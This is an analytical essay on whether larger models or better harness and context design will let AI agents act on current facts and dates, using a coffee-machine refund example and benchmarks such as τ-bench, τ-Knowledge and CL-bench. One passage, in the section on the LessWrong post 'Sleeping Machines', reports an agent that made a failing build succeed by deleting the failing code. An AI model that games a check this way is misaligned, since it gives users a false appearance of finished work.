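# Larger Models or Better Architecture: Whether Scaling Can Give AI Agents a Grasp of Context and Time

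## What an AI agent has to go on when it acts

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, over several steps, toward a goal. Programmers use agents to edit code and run tests, and companies use them to answer customers, change bookings and pay refunds. Agents in these jobs often make errors that have little to do with intelligence, such as applying a rule the company dropped last week or getting the date wrong. Researchers and developers disagree about how to fix this. Some expect larger models, with more training and more room for input, to stop making these errors. Others think that no amount of training can supply a fact that lies outside the training data, and they want to improve the system that brings facts to the model. Judging between these views requires knowing what an agent has to go on when it acts, which is its weights and the input it has just received.

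### Weights and the training cutoff

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold whatever the model knows before it reads anything. The weights normally stay fixed after training, so developers publish a cutoff date for each model.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes two such dates. Its *Models overview* defines the reliable knowledge cutoff as the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, and the training data cutoff as the end of the broader range of data. The two can be months apart. For the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* lists a knowledge cutoff of February 2025, while *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the end of the training data in July 2025. This is probably because people keep writing about any given month for years, so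 the data contains little about the last months before a cutoff.

Claude Opus 5 came out on 24 July 2026, and both of its cutoffs fall in May 2026, so its knowledge was already about two months out of date at release. Anthropic promises not to retire it before 24 July 2027, when its knowledge will be about fourteen months out of date.

### The context window and the harness

Any information newer than a model's weights has to come in through the context window, the limited amount of text or other input the model can take into account at one time. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Opus 5's window holds a million tokens, or several hundred thousand English words. Windows are limited partly because of the computation required for attention, the operation by which a model relates the parts of its input to one another.

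The model by itself keeps nothing from one call to the next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a "stateless text-completion engine". If a customer's messages from yesterday are missing from today's context window, the model can't use them in its answer.

The harness is the software around a model that assembles its input, runs its tools and keeps its records. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes the basic loop. The harness sends the model the current state of the task, then searches the model's reply for a request to use a tool, such as a database search. It runs the tool, adds the result to the input and calls the model again, until the task looks complete. In Anthropic's coding product, for example, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the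 aim as giving the model, at every step, everything useful and nothing irrelevant or misleading. This is a fair description of a harness's purpose, though no real harness achieves it.

According to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, harnesses tend to get simpler as models improve, because the models take over work that harnesses used to do.

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows how much a harness has to make up for. The page, an Indonesian edition with the prompt in English, reproduces the instructions that Anthropic's own apps place before a conversation with the model. The prompt gives the end of May 2026 as the model's reliable knowledge cutoff and has a blank for today's date, which the software fills in. It also recounts how Anthropic suspended two other models on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls and restored access on 1 July,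 and adds that Opus 5 has this information "only from this notice". Between the versions of 30 October and 9 November, Anthropic changed the newest Fable model named in the prompt from 5.1 to 5.2, giving Opus 5 information it would otherwise have needed new training to learn.

This help reaches only people who use Anthropic's apps. Anthropic's *System prompts* says the updates do not apply to the programming interface that other companies use to build on the same models, so a shop that builds its own agent with that interface has to write its own notices.

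### What scaling adds

Scaling means improving a model by adding parameters (another word for weights), training data or computation. It now takes three forms.

The oldest form of scaling is pretraining, in which developers have a model predict the next token in an enormous body of text and adjust the weights to reduce its errors. The case for making pretraining bigger rests on scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how prediction error falls as parameters and tokens increase. A newer form is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and the developers adjust the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The last form uses more computation on each answer without changing the weights. The model may write out a longer chain of reasoning, or the system may sample several answers and check them against each other. Opus 5 has an effort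 setting for this, which users choose to suit the job.

In practice these overlap. Qiu (2026), in *Context Scaling*, a position paper without experiments of its own, points out that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks changes the weights and also often lets a model make use of more computation per answer. Qiu's notation helps to keep the pieces apart. He writes a model as

P_θ(d | c),

the probability of a decision *d* given a context *c*, where θ stands for the weights. Pretraining and reinforcement learning change θ. Extra computation per answer goes into finding a better *d*. The context *c* comes from outside the model, and Qiu gives the work of supplying it a budget of its own.

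Scaling may still have some bearing on *c*. Reinforcement learning can train a habit of looking things up, and an agent with that habit will fetch part of its own context if the harness gives it the tools. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026), for example, agents usually called a clock when the request left out the date. But scaling cannot put a fact into finished weights if that fact did not exist when training ended.

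### A refund request

In an invented case, a customer writes to an online shop on Wednesday 14 October 2026 to ask for her money back on a coffee machine. The shop delivered it on 23 September, 21 days earlier. Until 7 October the shop refunded any return within 30 days. Since then, customers get their money back for 14 days after delivery and store credit from day 15 to day 30. Staff may make one goodwill exception per customer in any twelve months, and this customer had hers in March.

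The right answer is store credit. An agent that relies on what shops usually do, or on this shop's old policy, will pay her in cash. An agent that has the new policy but not her record may offer her a goodwill exception, which she has already used. An agent without today's date cannot tell whether she is past day 14.

| What the agent needs | Can the weights hold it? | If not, why not |
|---|---|---|
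| How to read a complaint, write a reply and count days | Yes | |
| What refund policies are usually like | Yes | |
| This shop's policy before 7 October | Perhaps, if the shop had it on a public page | |
| The policy since 7 October | No | The shop wrote it after the cutoff |
| The delivery date | No | The delivery came after the cutoff, and the record is private |
| The goodwill exception in March | No | It came before the cutoff, but the record is private |
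| Today's date | No | It changes every day |

If the old policy in the third row did get into the weights, the agent is worse off than if it had no information about this shop, because a remembered rule seems like a reason not to check. The training cutoff is only part of the difficulty. A model trained yesterday would still lack the March exception, because the shop's customer records are not on the public web. The shop could train a model further on its own records, but it would have to do so again after every sale and every change of policy.

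The lower four rows are deployment state, meaning the facts about the present user, files, rules and surroundings that a task depends on. Qiu distinguishes deployment state, which is everything that could inform the decision, from the context the model receives, which is a selection from it. Some deployment state may not be written down. In *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026), a test in which an AI system has to build a support agent for a simulated retailer, the client hands over case transcripts, email archives and slide decks. Some of the documents contradict each other, and a few rules exist only in the client's head. *PolicyBank* (2026) deals with the case closest to the coffee machine, in which the rules change after a company has put its agent to work and the agent has to adapt before anyone can redeploy the system.

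### Contextual and temporal grounding

Contextual grounding means acting on the deployment state of the case at hand rather than on what is usual. The refund agent is grounded in this way if it offers store credit because of the shop's current rule and the customer's record.

*$\tau$-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop and an airline, with a second language model playing the customer. The agent receives the company's policy at the start and can reach customer records only through tools. The airline lets anyone cancel within 24 hours of booking. After that, business passengers can still cancel, but economy passengers need travel insurance and a reason it covers, unless the airline cancelled the flight. The policy opens with the current time, which the agent needs to apply the 24-hour rule. The cancellation tool does not check eligibility, so it will process refunds that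 the policy forbids.

Yao and colleagues then removed the policy and ran the tests again. The success rate of GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the retail tasks. The retail rules were close to common sense, so the agent could guess most of them, and Yao and colleagues concluded that its successes there depended little on reading the policy. Models have improved a great deal since, and the scores are now only of historical interest. The gap between the two domains still matters when reading agent benchmarks, because an agent can appear to be using the policy it was given wherever the local rules match the usual ones.

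An agent can also fail when the information it needs is already in its context window. In one of the retail cases, a customer wanted to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. The policy allowed only one exchange per order and told the agent to collect all the items first. GPT-4o had this policy in its input but exchanged one item by itself, which made the other exchange impossible. This kind of failure needs a different fix from one caused by missing information.

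Temporal grounding means knowing the present time, how long ago things happened and how long things take, and acting accordingly. To handle the refund, the agent needs to know the date, that the order was delivered 21 days ago and that the last exception was seven months ago. If the customer asks whether her credit will arrive by Friday, the agent also needs to know how long the shop takes to issue one.

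Of these pieces, *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) notes that training data teach a model how long tasks take people, and that a harness can supply a timestamp. But the model has no access to its own speed or to the time that passes while it works. The definition includes "acting accordingly" because a timestamp alone does not guarantee that an agent will act on it. *AgentTime* (2026), drawing on earlier tests of whether agents refresh old information, reports that agents keep failing even when they have a timestamp.

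Philosophers also use "grounding" for the question of whether a machine's words mean anything to it, which is separate from whether an agent acts on the right facts.

### The dispute

Both sides can accept that fixed weights will never contain a rule written after the training cutoff. They disagree about whether a better model with a larger context window will find and use such facts with little help, or whether the improvement has to come from the design of the system. One position is that making models larger addresses the wrong problem, because the missing facts were never in the training data. A second is that more capable models with longer context windows will be enough, because they will read whatever they are given and look up the rest. A third is that agents need better architecture. Some supporters of this view would build it around the model, in the harness. Others would build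 it inside the model, through continual learning (lasting change in a model's behaviour from experience after release) or a world model (a learned component that predicts how a situation will change).

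## The argument that larger models answer the wrong question

Qiu, of Fudan University and the Shanghai Innovation Institute, uses the term "context bottleneck" for cases where a capable model gets a task wrong because the deployment state never reached it in a usable form. Proponents of the strong form of the argument think that developers who respond by training a larger model are spending money in the wrong place.

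Qiu himself is more careful, listing context as one possible bottleneck alongside the model's knowledge, its reasoning, the control of its actions and how people specify its objective. He leaves open when context is the one that limits a system. *Context Scaling* reports no experiment, so the case rests on its logic, which is strict but narrow, and on results from other groups, which are mixed.

### Three budgets

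Qiu's complaint is partly about bookkeeping. Accounts of AI progress usually count what developers spend on training and, more recently, on computation per answer. They mostly leave out what it costs to bring a system the facts it needs. Qiu therefore splits the spending into three budgets:

- The training budget, B_θ, pays for the weights.
- The decision-time budget, B_d, pays for proposing, searching through and checking possible answers.
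- The context-infrastructure budget, B_c, pays for acquiring, representing, selecting and storing the information that the model gets to see.

He then writes the behaviour of the whole system as

Q_θ,π(d | x; B_θ, B_d, B_c),

the probability of a decision *d* given the deployment state *x*, where π stands for the policies and interfaces around the model. The simpler expression P_θ(d | c) took the input *c* as given. Here the input depends on what B_c has paid for.

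In the refund case, B_θ paid for the model's ability to read a complaint and count days. B_d might pay for a second check of the arithmetic. B_c pays for the link to the customer's record, the search that finds the policy page, and the employee who keeps that page current.

These budgets are hard to separate in agents, since an agent that thinks about what to search for uses B_d to get more out of B_c. Qiu accepts this and would credit a gain to one budget only if an experiment had held the other two fixed. He also distinguishes context scaling from longer context windows, because a million-token window full of static documentation may add little to the work.

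### Four ways to lose a fact

Qiu identifies four failures that can keep an agent from using the deployment state to make a good decision. In an availability failure, the agent cannot reach the relevant fact. The refund agent might have no tool that opens customer records, so it could not find the March exception. In a fidelity failure, the fact reaches the agent distorted. An automatic summary of the new policy might keep "refunds within 14 days" but drop the rule about store credit, so the agent would send the customer away with nothing.

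In a selection failure, the right text is in the store but doesn't reach the context window, or reaches it too late. For example, the agent might search for "refund policy", get the old page at the top of the results and stop there. In a utilization failure, the accurate new policy reaches the window on time, but the agent pays out cash anyway.

Qiu assigns the first three mainly to the infrastructure and utilization mainly to the model. He adds that the boundary is unclear, because the order and layout of an input affect how a given model uses it. The distinction is useful mostly because the complaint that an agent "lacks context" could refer to any of the four, and they need different fixes. Better training directly improves utilization, and it also improves selection when the agent does its own searching. It can do very little about availability, because when information is missing, even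 a capable agent can at most notice the gap and ask someone.

### The limit on guessing

The refund example shows why the argument is more than a matter of taste. Suppose that an agent remembers the shop's old policy from training, that the old policy still holds with probability 0.7, and that nothing in the input shows which policy applies. The customer is on day 21, so the right answer is cash under the old rule and store credit under the new one. Let *p* be the probability that the agent pays cash. Its chance of being right is

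0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p.

The agent's chance of being right rises with *p* and reaches its maximum of 0.7 when the agent always pays cash. An agent that paid cash 70% of the time, to match the odds, would be right only 58% of the time. The formula does not include the model's size. A model of any size produces some value of *p*, and that value cannot vary with the policy in force, because none of the model's input varies with the policy.

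A larger model can still reach the ceiling by accurately estimating how often shops change their rules and then guessing consistently. It can also use weak hints. If the customer mentions "your new rules", the input carries some information about the policy, and the ceiling rises. The proof is strict, but it covers only inputs that contain no clue about the policy.

The 70% figure is also an average over many shops, or over many weeks at one shop, so it doesn't show where the errors fall. At the shop that changed its rule on 7 October, an agent that always guesses the old rule pays cash to every customer between day 15 and day 30 until somebody notices. A human clerk who hadn't heard about the change would make the same mistake, but probably not for the whole company at once.

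How much this matters depends on the 0.7. Where local rules are close to the usual ones, as in *τ-bench*'s retail tasks, a good guess is nearly as good as the facts. Even the best guesses are unreliable where rules change often, and less reliable still where each case has its own facts. For example, no amount of general knowledge about shops would let a model reliably guess whether a particular customer used her exception in March.

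### An agent that can look

Most agents do not have to guess, because the harness gives them tools. Let *q* be the chance that the agent obtains the current policy, *u* the chance that it then acts correctly, and *b* the chance that it is right without the policy, here 0.7. Then

accuracy = qu + (1 − q)b.

The first term covers the cases where the agent finds the policy, and the second covers the cases where it falls back on its best guess. The table uses invented values to show how the formula behaves.

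| Agent | q | u | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any model with no way to obtain the policy | 0 | any | 70% at best |
| Small model that has to search | 0.5 | 0.95 | 82.5% |
| Large model that has to search | 0.9 | 0.99 | 96.1% |
| Small model with the policy in its prompt | 1 | 0.95 | 95% |
| Large model with the policy in its prompt | 1 | 0.99 | 99% |

The large model beats the small one by 13.6 points when both have to search for the policy, and 10 of those points come from finding it more often. A small model that found the policy nine times in ten would score 92.5%. So a larger model can be a good solution to missing facts, provided it can access them.

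Putting the policy into the small model's prompt does almost as well, and it is probably cheaper than using a larger model for every call. But it works only if somebody at the shop knows beforehand which document the agent will need. That is easy with one refund policy, but with several hundred documents the shop has to solve the search problem itself to choose what goes into the prompt.

The formula also gives a simple case of what Qiu calls effective-context value, which is the expected usefulness of a decision with a given input minus its expected usefulness with a stated baseline input. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, adding the policy to the prompt is worth *u* − *b*, which is 0.25 for the small model and 0.29 for the large one. In this example, the larger model gains more from the same document. An agent that misread policies so often that *u* fell below *b* would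 do better without them.

The argument therefore proves that every model faces the same ceiling when it lacks facts that its weights cannot hold, but not that *q* and *u* stop rising as models improve. Two results in Qiu's own survey support different conclusions. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, a smaller model that could search a large collection of text sometimes beat a larger model that could not, when both setups had used the same amount of training computation. But Jin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a model when and what to search for. On factual questions, it did 20–41% better, in relative terms, than standard retrieval systems, which search a store of documents and place the results in the context window. The gain came partly from changing the weights.

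### A bank with 698 documents

A test of customer-service agents allows a rough check of the formula with real models. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) extends *τ-bench* to a simulated bank. The agent has to work from 698 documents, about 195,000 tokens in all, covering products, internal procedures and many of the tools. It can use one of these tools only after finding the document that mentions it. The agent succeeds if the bank's records end up in the right state. The average task depends on 18.6 documents.

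Shi and colleagues varied the agent's access to the documents. Without them, models solved about 2% of the tasks on average. When the agents searched for the documents themselves, the best result was 25.5%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. With only the necessary documents in the prompt, the best result was 39.7%, from Claude Opus 4.5. With all 698 documents in the prompt, the best models solved about 12%.

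The 2% score supports the argument, since general knowledge of how banks work was almost no help. The 39.7% score counts against it. The invented table assumed that an agent with the right policy acts correctly at least 95% of the time, but the best model in this test did so on only about two tasks in five. Opus 4.5 scored 24.7% when it searched for documents itself. With *u* at 0.397 and *b* at 0.02, the formula implies that *q* was about 0.6. If Opus 4.5 had been given every document it needed, its score would have risen to 39.7%. If it had instead made perfect use of the documents it had already found, its score would have risen to about 61%. The estimate is crude, because the formula treats finding the policy as all or nothing and a real task needs many documents. Still, more of the loss seems to have come from utilization, the failure that Qiu attributes mainly to the model.

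Finding documents also depended on the model. With the same search tool, Opus 4.5 brought 57% of the necessary documents into its context, while GPT-5.2 without reasoning brought in 28%. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the necessary documents, it solved 15.7% of the tasks without reasoning and 32.7% with a high reasoning setting. Extra computation at decision time, a form of scaling, doubled its success on the same documents.

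Shi and colleagues attribute about 23% of the failures to inefficient searching and unwarranted assumptions. In one task, the customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus. Many agents assumed this meant credit cards and recommended several, although the bank also pays referral bonuses on other kinds of account. In another task, the bank automatically rejects any credit limit increase while a dispute is pending, so the order of the customer's two requests matters, but many agents followed the order in which the customer made them. A better model could plausibly avoid both mistakes without any change to the documents or the tools.

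Newer models do score much higher. Sierra, which developed the test and sells customer-service agents, reported about 63 percentage points of headroom in a post that discusses Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which implies a best score of about 37% at the time. On the *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for the same test, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max led at the start of December 2026 with 51.3%, and models from xAI and Meta were less than a point behind. Artificial Analysis runs the test independently, and differences in the setup may explain part of the rise from 25.5%. If most of the rise is real, model developers have about doubled the success rate in nine months on a task that depends entirely on facts outside the models' weights. The best model still fails about half the time, which is too often to be useful to a bank.

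### Facts in plain view

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which Qiu also worked on, comes close to isolating utilization failure. Experts wrote 500 documents containing new or obscure material, such as the legal system of a fictional country or the manual of an imaginary product, and 1,899 tasks that depend on it. Each document contains everything the model needs, so it doesn't have to search for anything. Without the documents, a model solved under 1% of the tasks. With them, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

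*CL-bench* requires an answer to pass every check on its task, and the average task has 16.6 of them, so one omission fails an otherwise good answer. In one case, a user asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods by drone and demands a command that skips the safety checks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly replied that the manual contains no such command. But the workflow it offered instead left out the step that requests permission to use the airspace, which the manual requires, and did not specify which drone should go where. The answer passed two of the task's four checks, so *CL-bench* counts it as a failure.

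Input length explains only part of the difficulty. Success fell as inputs grew, but the average input was about 10,000 tokens, a small fraction of what these models can take in.

The types of error matter more to this argument than the scores. Dou and colleagues found that stronger models ignored the document less often. Ignoring it played a part in 55% of GPT-5.1's failures and 66% of those of Doubao 1.6, a ByteDance model near the bottom of the table. Misapplying the document played a part in 60–66% of failures for all ten models, strong or weak. This suggests that better models take in more of the document but are not much better at applying it. Stronger models also fail less often, which weakens the contrast a little. As a share of all answers, misapplication comes to about 55% for Doubao 1.6 and 47% for GPT-5.1.

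More reasoning helped less here than at the simulated bank, raising GPT-5.1's score from 21.2% to 23.7%. Its successor, GPT-5.2, did worse, at 18.1%. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

### What a stronger model leaves undone

In *From Model Scaling to System Scaling*, Gu (2026), of the University of California, Berkeley, considers the objection that stronger models will eventually solve these problems by themselves. Gu agrees that better models will make such failures rarer, but somebody still has to decide what information the agent may see, which actions it may take and how to trace an error afterwards. In the refund case, the shop could protect itself, however good the agent is, by building its payment tool to refuse any cash refund after day 14 unless a member of staff approves it.

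This is a good reason to build a careful system around any model, but it differs from Qiu's point because it concerns permission and control. A shop could accept this whole argument and still find that buying a better model was the quickest way to get more refunds right.

Gu's discussion of memory is closer to the dispute. An agent might keep a note that says which file loads a program's data. If a programmer then reorganises the code, the note becomes false, but a search will still rank it highly and the agent will act on it with confidence. Gu calls such notes "stale-but-confident" and wants agents to treat a stored fact as a hypothesis until they have checked it against the current state of things. The old refund policy in a model's weights is stale in the same way, but nobody can edit it. A larger model may well remember more such facts, but whether it also checks them more often depends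 on its training.

Gu also concedes that the quality of a model's reasoning and the quality of its input are hard to separate, since an improvement in either can make up for a weakness in the other. Gu concludes that progress will depend on system design as much as on stronger models, which is a much milder claim than that larger models answer the wrong question.

The strong version of this argument is common among companies that sell the infrastructure. In *AI agents aren't lacking intelligence*, Palmer, a senior director at the search software company Elastic, uses an example much like the refund, a billing dispute in which the agent needs the customer's account history, recent transactions, the product documentation and the current refund policy. Palmer recommends a platform that brings such data together. The example is fair, but Palmer offers no measurements, and the *τ-Knowledge* results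 suggest that a bank with such a platform would still have had many failures.

### A practitioner's version

*Sleeping Machines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the argument from experience. Its author, a company founder who designs AI systems, draws on about 20 agent deployments over 18 months and some 500 hours of design, debugging and analysis. The post opens with an agent assigned to make a broken program build without errors. An hour later, the agent had made the build succeed by deleting the parts that were failing.

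Some of the post's complaints bear on context. One is that models have memory without priorities. A model with a very long window can hold a whole novel and still miss the one fact that matters on page 60, because it cannot tell which facts matter. The author compares a bigger window to a larger attic in which nobody can find the passport. Another complaint is that agents lack a world model, so they can describe a situation but cannot work out what their actions will lead to over several steps. The author's example is video generators, which still bend knives and make objects jump from place to place.

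The third is repeated mistakes. One of the author's agents, which managed computer operations, tried four wrong fixes and then went back to the first as if it were new, apologising each time. The record of its earlier attempts was no longer in its input.

In Qiu's terms, the passport case is a selection failure, and the repeated fixes are an availability failure that a simple log might have prevented. The deleted code fits none of his four categories. The agent had the facts it needed but not the purpose behind the instruction, which Qiu would treat as a problem with how people specify objectives. A more capable model might do better here, since most programmers would guess that the user wanted to keep the program.

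The author claims only medium confidence that the failures are general and doesn't report how often each occurred. The post also doesn't compare stronger and weaker models, so it can't show whether scaling would have helped. One commenter who liked the post asked for more case reports.

It does contain something rare in this debate, a set of dated predictions, to which the author later attached odds in the comments:

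- By June 2026, at least one of the top three open-source agent frameworks would include a memory of past episodes, with nightly consolidation as the default (about 40%).
- By December 2026, at least two major commercial model interfaces would give calibrated uncertainty scores for single tokens or short spans of text, so that an agent could tell when to look something up (about 35%).
- By January 2027, explicit limits on time and computation would be standard in more than half of the serious deployments that people discuss at major engineering conferences (about 80%).
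- By June 2027, a widely used coding agent would include a world model and succeed over 20% more often on complex projects than agents that rely on context alone (about 50%).

The June 2026 prediction came close but did not clearly come true. Gu compared three harnesses in the spring of 2026, and all of them moved material from finished sessions into lasting memory. The most likely candidate was OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, but Gu does not describe the process as nightly or as the default. Qiu mentions that OpenClaw writes lasting notes just before it replaces a long history with a shorter summary, which happens whenever the context window fills up, at any hour. The prediction also refers to a "top three" that the post never defines.

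The December prediction is harder to judge. A score is calibrated if, for example, statements scored at 80% turn out to be true about 80% of the time. In May 2026 Gu still listed calibrated uncertainty among the things agents lacked when deciding whether to search. That counts mildly against the prediction, but it describes research seven months before the deadline and does not cover what the commercial interfaces offer. The author thought this prediction the least likely of the four.

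The author also said they would give up the whole view if none of the four developments is mainstream by January 2028, but that test is easy to pass. By the author's own odds, the chance that all four fail is about 4% if they are independent (0.6 × 0.65 × 0.2 × 0.5), and at most 20% however they are related. The author even said that limits on time and computation were already everywhere in production under other names. Wide adoption would show that developers find these parts useful with the models they have, but larger models might still need them less. Only the June 2027 prediction compares an agent's performance with and without the added part, and the author gave it even odds.

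## The argument that scale and longer context windows will be enough

Defenders of scaling expect capable models to find the facts they need and keep their own notes. They therefore expect most of the software that developers now write for these purposes to be temporary. If they are right, a company that wants a better agent should keep its harness simple and wait for the next model.

### Computation against hand-built rules

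The argument usually starts from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use large amounts of computation had outperformed methods built on human knowledge by a wide margin. He attributed this to the falling price of computation. A researcher who assumes the available computation is fixed can improve a program only by adding knowledge to it. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available, and a simpler program that can use it overtakes the one with the added knowledge.

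Most chess researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, but the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In the speech recognition contest that began in the 1970s, researchers who built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to others whose statistical models used much more computation.

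Each time, Sutton saw that built-in knowledge helped at once and pleased the researcher, but progress then leveled off, and the breakthrough came from search or learning on a larger scale. He concluded that researchers should build in only the methods a system can use to discover things, not what people have already discovered.

The same argument might apply to agents. Suppose the developers at the online shop write a rule that whenever a message contains the word "refund", the harness puts the refund policy and the customer's last three orders into the prompt. The rule helps straight away, but it misses a customer who writes only that her coffee machine arrived broken, and it misses the goodwill exception in March if she has placed three orders since. The developers can add more rules, each of which will help for a while, or they can give the model a search tool and let it decide what to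 look up. A weak model would do this worse than the rules, but the results would improve with every new model, without further work by the developers.

Sutton's examples apply only partly here, because they concern what a system does with information it already has. A chess program has the complete position before every move, and a speech recogniser has the whole recording. The examples give good reason to expect that models will take over choosing and arranging context, but they have little bearing on whether the shop ever recorded the March exception or lets the agent see it.

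Sutton himself doesn't side with the people who want to scale language models either. In his essay, he calls for agents that can discover as people do, whereas a model trained on human writing arguably contains a great deal of what people have already discovered. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he now thinks that large language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence. He has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Defenders of scaling can accept his account of AI's history and reject his view of language models, but then they can't also appeal to his authority.

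### What developers have already deleted

Some developers think the lesson is already repeating itself with agents. *The importance of Agent Harness in 2026* applies Sutton's essay to them and gives examples of companies discarding their own work. Manus, which makes a general-purpose agent, rebuilt its harness five times in six months to remove rigid assumptions. Vercel, a web hosting company, removed 80% of its agent's tools, after which the agent took fewer steps and responded faster.

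Anthropic has published the most detail. Its model Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up long jobs too early as it neared the limit of its context window, so Anthropic's engineers had the harness clear the window and restart the model with a written handover. The later Opus 4.5 did not wrap up early, and Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) calls the leftover resets "dead weight". An engineer at Anthropic then also removed the sprints, each covering one feature, from a harness for building whole applications. Opus 4.6 worked coherently for more than two hours without them.

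Evidence about memory bears more directly on whether scaling is enough. *Agent Harness Design* compares three models on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, using the same setup for compaction (replacing a long history with a shorter summary so that work can continue). Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% regardless of its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 84%. Since Anthropic changed only the model, the harness can't account for the rise. Better summaries are probably only part of the explanation, because the newer models may also have been better at searching.

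The notes that models keep while playing the video game Pokémon show the change more directly. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files, two of them near-duplicates about caterpillars, and was still in the second town. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had won three of the game's badges. It had ten files in orderly folders, including a list of lessons from its own failures, although nobody had given it a better rule about what to remember.

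Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company cut over 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code, its coding agent, for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (2026) predicts that the next generation of models will absorb almost all harness code, including compaction strategies. McAteer, an engineer who builds agents, explains in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (2026) how this could happen. Developers now run reinforcement learning inside the harness, so the model learns to do what the harness used to do for it. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work across several context windows by compacting its own history. McAteer lists memory among the things that models might absorb next. He expects permissions to stay outside the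 model, because a limit enforced only by the agent's own judgement would not constrain it.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and sells the models, so its figures need an independent check. But the content of the deleted instructions is informative whatever the exact loss. Under one old rule, Claude Code was to write almost no comments in its code. Under the replacement, it is to match the surrounding code, so the model has to look at the particular case. Anthropic also advises users to keep their own project files short and use most of the space for the project's peculiarities. General rules of conduct are therefore disappearing from the prompt while local facts stay, as one would expect if the weights can absorb habits but not the state of a particular deployment.

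The engineer who dropped the sprints kept the parts of the harness that plan and check the work. The checker had become a waste of money on easier jobs but still caught real gaps on hard ones. The engineer thinks the space of useful harness designs moves to harder tasks as models improve, rather than shrinking.

### Amodei's case

The fullest argument that models need no new way of learning comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, his February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Amodei has believed since 2017 that clever techniques matter little compared with the amount of computation, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at any scale, and a few measures that keep the calculations numerically stable. He calls this the "big blob of compute" hypothesis and regards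 it as much the same idea as the one in Sutton's essay.

His first ingredient is generalization. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, trained on a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the web and began to do things its training had not specifically covered. Given a list of house prices and floor areas, it would continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is now going through the same transition, from mathematics contests to code to many other tasks. On a wide range of these, he said, performance rises with the logarithm of training time, so each doubling of training time adds about the same improvement.

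The second part of the argument is in-context learning, in which a model learns a pattern or a fact from its input without a change to its weights. Amodei described it to Patel as like human learning on the job, but a little weaker and shorter-term. A person would need days or weeks to read a million words, while a model can take in a comparable amount at once. On this view, a model gets its general skill from training and the details of the job from its context window, and the two "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center.

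Amodei hedged this claim, saying that he didn't know for sure, that there might be gaps, and that the two ingredients would provide at least a large fraction of the goal. He was more confident of the weaker claim that they are enough to bring in trillions of dollars of revenue. Anthropic was also working on continual learning, and he saw a good chance of success within a year or two. When Patel asked why solving it wouldn't reveal other missing abilities, Amodei replied that people had said language models could handle grammar but not meaning, or that they couldn't reason, and that these barriers had disappeared as models grew. He granted that some barriers are real, and that continual learning may be one.

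Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on an AI news site, quotes a bolder version from Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI. Lambert wrote that if developers just keep scaling, they will get something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". The article also quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, who predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026. Douglas's prediction depends on solving a problem that Lambert expects scaling to make irrelevant.

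Amodei said that nothing prevents longer context windows from working and that the obstacles are in engineering and inference (running a trained model). As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token to avoid recomputing them. This store, the KV cache, grows with the input and takes up scarce memory on the chips. Patel objected that windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but had since stayed in roughly the same range. He added that users notice models getting worse when the input is very long. Amodei answered that performance can drop this way when a developer trains a model on short inputs and then sells it with a long window.

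That is a plausible explanation, but it moves part of the difficulty from running models to training them, and Amodei acknowledged that training on long inputs may be harder. Patel suggested that longer training examples would also mean fewer examples for the same amount of computation, then moved on before Amodei could answer. Amodei also said he no longer follows the technical details at this level.

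### The video editor

Patel's main objection came from his own business. His video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like and which trade-offs he prefers. He has tried for years to give language models simpler jobs, such as picking the best clips from a transcript, and finds their work perhaps a seven out of ten. An employee at that level would improve with feedback, he said, but he has no comparable way to help the models improve.

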